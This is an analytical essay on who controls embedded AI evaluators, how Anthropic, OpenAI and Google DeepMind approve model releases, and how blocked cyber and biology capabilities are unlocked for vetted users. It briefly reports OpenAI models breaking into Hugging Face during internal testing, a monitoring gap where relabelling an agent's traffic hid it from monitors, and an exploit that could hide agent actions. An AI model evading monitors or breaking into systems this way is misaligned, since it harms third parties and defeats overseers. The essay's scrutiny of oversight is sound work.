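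Biasing the audit in Enron's favour made little sense for Andersen as a whole. Enron's fees were less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, and the scandal destroyed the firm. But those fees mattered much more to the partners who ran the Enron account. A penalty on an organisation may therefore not deter the person who writes the report, especially if that person doesn't expect to be caught. An AI evaluator could have the same problem if one team's jobs depend on one developer.

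The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed several of these incentives. It barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it made independent members of a company's board, rather than its managers, responsible for choosing the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can fine or ban them. Compulsory fees from listed companies fund the PCAOB, but each company still pays its own auditor.

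The PCAOB helped mainly by making auditors more likely to be caught doing poor work. Some foreign governments refused to let it inspect auditors in their countries. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) used this difference to compare auditors of US-listed foreign companies who faced inspection with those who did not. Auditors who faced inspection were more willing to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its controls. This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because governments did not decide at random whether to admit inspectors, but it suggests that oversight helps even when the client pays the auditor.

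In 2023, the inspectors still found at least one serious deficiency in 46% of the audits they reviewed, though they deliberately select many of the riskier ones. They can identify deficiencies because auditing has written standards for how much evidence an audit opinion needs. AI evaluation has no such standards yet, so a similar board could at first check little beyond evaluators' records and conflicts of interest.

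### The first embedded assessments

In AI, the question of who controls evaluators became pressing with embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. They can learn far more than evaluators who test from outside, but they depend more on the developer's goodwill.

METR carried out the first such assessment over three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026. One flaw it found, according to Charnock and colleagues, was that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and hid it from the monitors. The assessment was a one-off, and a follow-up was only tentatively planned. METR included its findings in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which it could publish without the companies' approval, though it removed some context without marking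 each omission.

OpenAI's terms that summer were tighter. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research tested the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents. They were accompanied on site and used devices that never left the building. They found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told them it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

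METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which overlapped with this exercise, was supposed to last two days. Reuters reported that it grew to six days over three visits after the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. The terms allowed OpenAI to redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement.

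METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. METR takes no money from AI companies, so this pressure did not come from a fee.

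### Two pledges and a contract with Accenture

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" in a post quoted in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic followed its own safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would offer employee-like access too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

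On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that Accenture knows how businesses and governments use AI in practice. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

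Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, citing the work's "importance and urgency", but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources (AFP, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter that set minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Under these conditions, frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.

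Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Unless that business is insignificant, the choice of Accenture does not meet the letter's second condition. A damaging report could lose Accenture the joint business as well as the evaluation contract. Andersen was in the same position with Enron. This is not evidence that Faculty would hide anything, and its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports.

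### The dispute over who edits the report

In early October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. According to two people familiar with the talks, both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October.

The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. This concern is reasonable, because an evaluator who spends months inside one developer and then moves to another cannot forget how the first one trains its models. Charnock and colleagues add that embedded evaluators may see sensitive material by accident, and that a company that shares documents may later have to disclose them in a lawsuit. Information about safeguards could also help attackers.

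Some of the proposed protections would make evaluators less independent. One was to have company employees watch evaluators work, which could make staff less willing to speak frankly. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would limit leaks, but it would also leave an evaluator with fewer other clients, and so with more to lose by upsetting the developer.

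Trade secrets can also be evidence about risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a training exercise rewards a model for cheating. To show this, the evaluator has to describe the exercise, which the developer may consider a trade secret. If the developer can remove the description, readers can't check the finding.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody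 tells them so.

Anthropic published a clearer arrangement on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR was the only evaluator in it.

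Anthropic gave six METR staff members office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified, without revealing what they cover.

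Anthropic compared this to bank supervision, in which US regulators keep permanent staff at the largest banks. The access may well be similar, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to continue the arrangement.

SecureBio started in the first tier with a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. A trial period makes sense when an evaluator has never handled a developer's secrets, but it also means the evaluator writes its first report knowing that the developer will then decide whether to move the evaluator to a higher tier.

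### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research and METR study whether models might act against their developers' intentions. Transluce checks the quality of evaluations, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The table compares their terms with those of Anthropic's two main evaluators.

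| Evaluator | Scope | Length | Access | Publication and redaction | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Ongoing | Close to that of internal risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | METR uses its own funds |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Tests of models, alignment and safeguards | Five-year investment plan | Details unsettled in September | Anthropic reserves approval over new evaluators' reports | Anthropic pays |
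| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly subvert their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, six people | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not for being unfavourable | Not reported |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; a monitoring assessment is under discussion | Not reported | Samples of saved model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's stated practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose major cuts | METR takes no company money |
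| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, evaluations, documents and approved researchers | No public results on models used only internally | Not reported |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Not reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly informs OpenAI's researchers; some public findings | Not reported |

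Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publicly explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

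Under a further restriction, which thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo cannot find it in the logs, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from having unverified claims published, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence least likely to be written down.

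Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The article discloses that Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

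OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to some of the most sensitive models and tools its researchers use.

These replies have some merit, since no law required OpenAI to give outside evaluators access, and a narrow assessment can still find something important. But the agreements fall well short of employee-like access. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than the broad misalignment survey METR had proposed. Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was a central purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's pledge. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers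 OpenAI dismissed in October, recalled asking colleagues why evaluators still had to negotiate for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised it.

Goodfire's arrangement looks more like consulting than evaluation. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may be very useful for safety, but OpenAI should probably not count it as an independent check.

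### What each remedy would change

The easiest remedy is disclosure. PCAOB rules require auditors to describe in writing any relationship that might affect their independence, before they take on a client and every year afterwards. AI evaluators could do the same, and could also publish the terms of their contracts that cover access and redaction. Disclosure would help readers decide how much to trust a report, but it would not reduce what an evaluator loses by reporting candidly.

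Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice more biased. In the experiments in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when the other person knew about the conflict, and the people they advised did not correct for it enough. Professional evaluators with reputations to protect may behave better than these volunteers, but disclosing conflicts in a report is not a sufficient safeguard.

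Cooling-off periods address the risk that evaluators will favor a developer they hope to work for. Charnock et al. note that nuclear regulation, bank supervision and auditing all have them, whereas California's restriction ends with the audit. A long ban would make it harder to recruit evaluators, because people with the right skills often want to work at frontier developers eventually. Rotating evaluators between developers would reduce the risk that they get too close to one company's staff, but each new team would have to learn the systems again. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who are not embedded could review the findings instead, which seems easier when there are so few evaluators.

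A ban on other business would prevent the Andersen problem, but it would also exclude many large consulting and technology firms, which have the staff to expand quickly. Developers could reply that a conflicted evaluator is better than none, which may be true for a routine test of safeguards. That argument is less convincing when the evaluator's job is to report publicly on whether the developer keeps its promises.

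Some evaluators, including METR, avoid the conflict of interest that fees create by refusing payment from companies. But they still need donors, and Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic money too unpredictable and too limited to support the whole field. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An unpaid evaluator can also lose its access, as METR and Redwood knew when they edited the Hugging Face report.

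Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would both choose and pay the evaluators. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. If each contract cost $2 million, for example, $30 million from one developer would pay for 15 evaluators.

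This comes closest to the arrangement in Gujarat. If contributions are voluntary, though, a developer that dislikes a report can leave, and the fund's managers may start to favour uncontroversial evaluators. The loss would at least be spread across the fund instead of falling on whoever wrote the report. A compulsory fund, which Kalkar and colleagues recommend, would remove the threat of withdrawal but would need a law. After the financial crisis, the US Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system for assigning rating agencies to certain securities. The commission published its study in 2012 but never adopted such a system.

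Pooled funding also does not determine who edits the report. An evaluator the fund assigns and pays would still need access to the developer's computers, staff and documents, and a developer with broad redaction rights could remove the most important evidence. The fund could insist on terms like those METR has at Anthropic and refuse to send anyone to a developer that demanded a veto. But unless the law required an evaluation, that developer could go without one.

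## Who inside a company approves the release of a model?

Unless a government steps in, a company's own management decides whether to release a model, and it can do so even after an outside evaluator publishes a damning report. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that describes how they make this decision, in very different amounts of detail. The frameworks differ most in whether anyone can stop a chief executive who wants to release a model.

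### Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, is built around risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and write the report. Other employees then look for gaps and weak methods, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The report and the internal comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may develop or deploy as a result.

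The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect most of the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Both also receive the report and the internal feedback.

Suppose a new model is ready two months after the last risk report, and tests show that it is far more useful for making biological weapons than any earlier model. Anthropic does not have to wait for the next report to release it, but must publish an analysis of the model's risks at release. The RSO must approve the release, but the board and the trust do not have to vote on it.

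The RSO therefore appears to have a veto, though the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive, and the RSO is on the chief executive's staff. The RSO also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations. Employees can report violations to another executive instead, and at least one board member must receive any complaint about the RSO.

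The board and the trust do get a veto in one situation. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because competitors' models already pose similar risks, so that its own would add little, both bodies have to approve the risk report explicitly. A veto makes sense here, because once one competitor is careless, the same argument could justify almost any release. However, Amodei and the RSO are presumably the first to judge whether the argument played a "major role" in their decision, and so whether they need approval.

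Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The trustees can therefore get a second opinion, but an unfavorable review would not block a release.

### OpenAI's advisers and the release of Astra

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the main internal reviewer is a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company. The group can only recommend which safeguards a model needs. "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or their designee, can approve or reject the recommendation.

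At OpenAI, a board committee called the Safety and Security Committee oversees release decisions. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become independent, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as its chair. OpenAI (2025) said the committee had the authority to delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns. This power is weaker than a rule that every release needs the committee's consent, because the committee has to hear about a problem in time and then act. Under a consent rule, it could block a release by doing nothing.

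The model that became GPT-6 Astra was the hardest case so far. In early August 2026, a few days of internal tests showed large gains in coding and hacking ability. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, the highest in its framework, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). At this level, the framework requires safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model. Goryachev explains in a blog post about the case that the Safety Advisory Group could find that Astra had crossed the threshold, find that it had not, or ask for a deeper investigation, but that leadership would make the decision.

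After more testing, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, because with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released the model two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

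OpenAI had known since early August that it might need the stronger safeguards, which makes the two days between the formal finding and the release look less hasty. It is harder to tell how anyone decided that those safeguards were enough. The framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that both sides could have cited if the Safety Advisory Group had thought the safeguards too weak and leadership had disagreed. An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure the company had to be, and concluded that the document was not much of a commitment.

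OpenAI also reorganised the work behind these judgements that summer. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Neither side disputes that senior staff in separate teams are now responsible for separate risks. This may deepen expertise in each risk, but someone still has to notice when a model's hacking skills make its behaviour in another area more dangerous. That job now seems to fall mainly to Jain and the Safety Advisory Group.

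### Google DeepMind's launch forum

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm. If a model reaches one, its developers prepare safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to a summary on the website ConductAtlas, an "appropriate corporate governance body" then gives approval before general release.

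Google (2026) names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. It may also be the body that judges the safety case, but the two descriptions do not establish this. Other groups advise. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the company's AI principles, with its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, as one of two chairs. The co-founder Shane Legg leads a separate AGI Safety Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can.)

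Directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, sit with senior Google managers on an AGI Futures Council. Google presents the council as a complement to the launch reviews, so it probably gives directors information and a chance to object rather than a vote on each model.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the April update, welcomed several of the changes but called the new governance section thin and said the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability. A forum may bring more expertise to a decision than two people can, but it makes it much harder to say who was responsible for releasing a model that should have been held back. If Anthropic made that mistake, everyone would know which two people had approved the release.

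### Models that stay inside the company

A review before public release comes too late for some risks. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, when no customer could use them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and EU law, covers models the company has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally, where the risk is that they get around human oversight. By November 2026, OpenAI had gone further, with *Managing frontier AI risk* describing safety reviews before each stage of a model's life, including internal deployment. In September, OpenAI had already argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It was still writing the framework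 for this.

Anthropic includes an internal model in its risk reports if the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research than those in earlier reports. This includes any model that does large-scale research without human direction. Once Anthropic decides that an internal model goes well beyond what it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The model can stay in use in the meantime, so the analysis comes after the risk has begun. In the next risk report, Anthropic must explain how it decided to use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

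In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in machine-learning research. All three companies therefore cover some internal use, but each has considerable discretion over which models are risky enough to be covered.

### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk into three "lines", following a model promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors. The first line is operational managers, who take risks to do business and are responsible for controlling those risks. The second line is specialists who set limits and challenge the managers. The third line is internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board rather than only to management.

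In a bank, for example, a loan officer approves a mortgage, the credit risk department sets the maximum loan size, and an internal auditor later checks a sample of loans against that limit. The auditor must not have approved any of those loans.

The AI companies' bodies fit this model only roughly.

| Line | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: operations | Research and product teams; chief executive | Research and product teams; leadership | Model teams; Launch Review forum |
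| Second: risk oversight | RSO and the experts who write the risk report | Safety Advisory Group; head of safety | Responsibility and Safety Council; AGI Safety Council |
| Third: internal audit | Nearest equivalents: regular internal reviews and a yearly outside check of procedure | Nearest equivalent: yearly assessment of its governance framework | Alphabet's internal auditors, if their work covers model risk |
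| Board level, above the lines | Board; Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety and Security Committee; board of OpenAI Ireland for EU purposes | Alphabet directors on the AGI Futures Council |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) belongs in the second line of defense but also approves releases, which is a first-line decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fits the second line better because it only recommends. But OpenAI's leadership can overrule the group, whereas the RSO can refuse approval. An overseer with a veto is partly responsible for every release, and so is a poor judge of whether past releases were mistakes. I would still prefer the veto if someone else reviews the decisions later.

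That later review is the weakest part at both companies. Anthropic commissions an outside check roughly once a year, but its policy limits this to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", a limit shared by management-system certificates. OpenAI's yearly assessment covers whether its governance framework is adequate and whether the company has kept to its EU commitments, but the company's legal department chooses many of the factors to consider. A true third line could compare the raw test results from the last six releases with what reached the chief executive, find out who had objected, and report directly to the board.

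### Who can move the thresholds

A company that controls its own framework can also change what counts as dangerous. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which cannot veto them. Under OpenAI's governance framework, the Safety Advisory Group, several senior officers and executive leadership can all propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight" rather than approval. OpenAI has 30 days after a material update to publish the changes and its reasons, while Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

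The largest change so far was Anthropic's in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

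Two weeks before that rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. The current, higher threshold covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. A separate threshold covers sabotage by misaligned models.

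The doubling part shows how much can depend on a definition. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double that rate, one year brings two years' progress, which is a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

Now suppose that without AI's help, progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year, and that AI keeps it at a factor of 9. AI has then doubled the rate, because two years at the slower rate would also give 3 × 3 = 9, but progress is no faster than before. In July 2026, Anthropic revised the policy to clarify that this case would not cross the threshold. It reasoned that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement.

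That argument is reasonable, but the revision took effect one week before the date that Anthropic's August risk report covered, when the company presumably had a good idea of where its models stood relative to the threshold. METR later estimated that progress was running at about twice its earlier pace, which was close enough to the threshold for the definition to matter. The board's approval gives some protection against a convenient change, but applying both the old and new definitions for one reporting period and publishing both results would give more.

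OpenAI faced a similar temptation with Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework in August while still deciding what to do about the model. But it judged Astra under the existing threshold and announced the unwelcome result. Changes can also make a framework stricter, as when Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse risks in April.

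### The case for letting executives decide

The people who built a model know it best, including which safeguards were finished only just before release, and they can act quickly. OpenAI issued a public warning within days of its first worrying results on Astra. When the chief executive has to approve a release, nobody can later claim that an outside certifier made the decision.

Executives do sometimes make large sacrifices for safety. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. In November, OpenAI also reported holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But the pause and the monitoring came after a public embarrassment, so they are weaker evidence of what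 the company would do about a problem known only to its staff.

The main objection is that the executives who judge the risk also answer for lost sales. This would matter even if they were completely honest. Suppose a month's delay costs a developer $500 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. For society as a whole, the delay prevents $1 billion of damage on average, which is more than it costs. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. If it would pay for only $20 billion of the damage, the delay saves its owners just $200 million on average, and an executive acting for them would release the model. With these invented figures, the delay would benefit the owners only if the company had to pay for more than half of the damage.

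In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges 80 incidents of "loss of control", including the Hugging Face break-in, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims yet. A trial could reveal what the Safety Advisory Group recommended and how often leadership disagreed, which would be better evidence of how the company approves releases than any of the published frameworks.

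### Who can remove the overseers

An overseer who could be fired for refusing to approve a release may hesitate to refuse. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has no stated protection from dismissal, so the officer's independence depends largely on who controls the board above the chief executive. The company disclosed who controls the board when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Fortune describes the structure in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026).

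The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so a delayed release does not cost them money. On almost everything else, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote. Public shareholders therefore have almost no control. The founders' special vote ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

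Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. As a public benefit corporation, the company has to balance commercial success with the public good, and the trust is meant to help it keep that balance over the long term. The founders' share also lets the founders keep control of the company while giving away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do.

The structure should make it easier for Anthropic to delay a model, because investors angry about lost revenue cannot vote out the directors. It does less to restrain a chief executive who is too willing to release one. Amodei, who approves releases, is also one of the seven founders and shares in their vote. If the trustees objected to a release, they would usually have to persuade the directors to intervene, or replace them with directors who would, which could take months, while a release takes days.

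The trust's powers have no end date, but they can change. Under its original 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. If a similar rule still applies and the founders' special share counts towards it, the founders alone could block an amendment but not pass one.

Formal power over a chief executive may also be hard to use. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

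## Who may unlock capabilities that are blocked for ordinary users?

Executives often approve a powerful model with some of its abilities blocked for the public. Other staff then review each application for access and decide who may use those abilities. These decisions get far less attention than a launch, even though they control access to the model's most dangerous abilities.

### One model under two names

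On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable comes with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data. For Mythos users, Anthropic lifts only the safeguards that interfere with their work. Its plan for approved biologists, for example, kept the hacking filters in place.

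Users can object to a block only if they notice it. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Fable at first switched models without telling users in cases of suspected copying. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the launch.

The November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, work the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a set of scientific tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Most users therefore lose very little, but a penetration tester, who attacks computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, could lose much of the model's usefulness. Anthropic has narrowed the filters over time. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that since September anyone may use Fable to look for software vulnerabilities,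 but not to write exploits, the programs that take advantage of them.

Because the two products share a model, unlocking takes only a change of account settings. A bad decision is therefore quick to reverse, but it is also easy to unlock something by accident. The shared model also affects evaluations, since a test of Fable shows how well the filters hold, which is of little help to someone deciding whether a customer should have Mythos.

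OpenAI restricts hacking assistance through filters outside the model and through the model's own refusals. Its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier that originally removed the outer filters from a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a Red tier that provides models specially trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced hacking requests with its filters on and 2.0% with Blue access, because the model itself still refused nearly all of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0%.

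### The programmes and their gatekeepers

Anthropic began with a closed list of organisations. In April 2026, it gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to the members of Project Glasswing, who secure critical software. Anthropic's stated purpose, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), was to give them time to fix vulnerabilities before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. The project started with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. In June, Anthropic added 150 organisations in sectors such as power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

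OpenAI started with a wider group than Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's short list with OpenAI's plan to offer its tools more broadly and unlock more capabilities for users who passed stricter checks. By October, Anthropic was also taking applications for several tiers of access. The table lists the main terms both companies publish.

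| Programme | Who can apply | What the developer checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cyber: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID or business registration, the applicant's security work, account security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic cyber: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also proof of genuine testing work and stricter security | Authorised attacks, exploit development |
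| Anthropic cyber: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems, and why the Red Team tier is not enough | Attack testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Anthropic life sciences | Life science researchers | Vetting under a programme developed with the US government | Professional biology research with Mythos |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Identity, intended use, risk; a hardware security key for individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models |
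| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Companies | Similar factors, with separate approval | Special cyber models and fewer refusals on the newest general models |
| OpenAI biology research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, research purpose, internal controls | General models for approved biology work |

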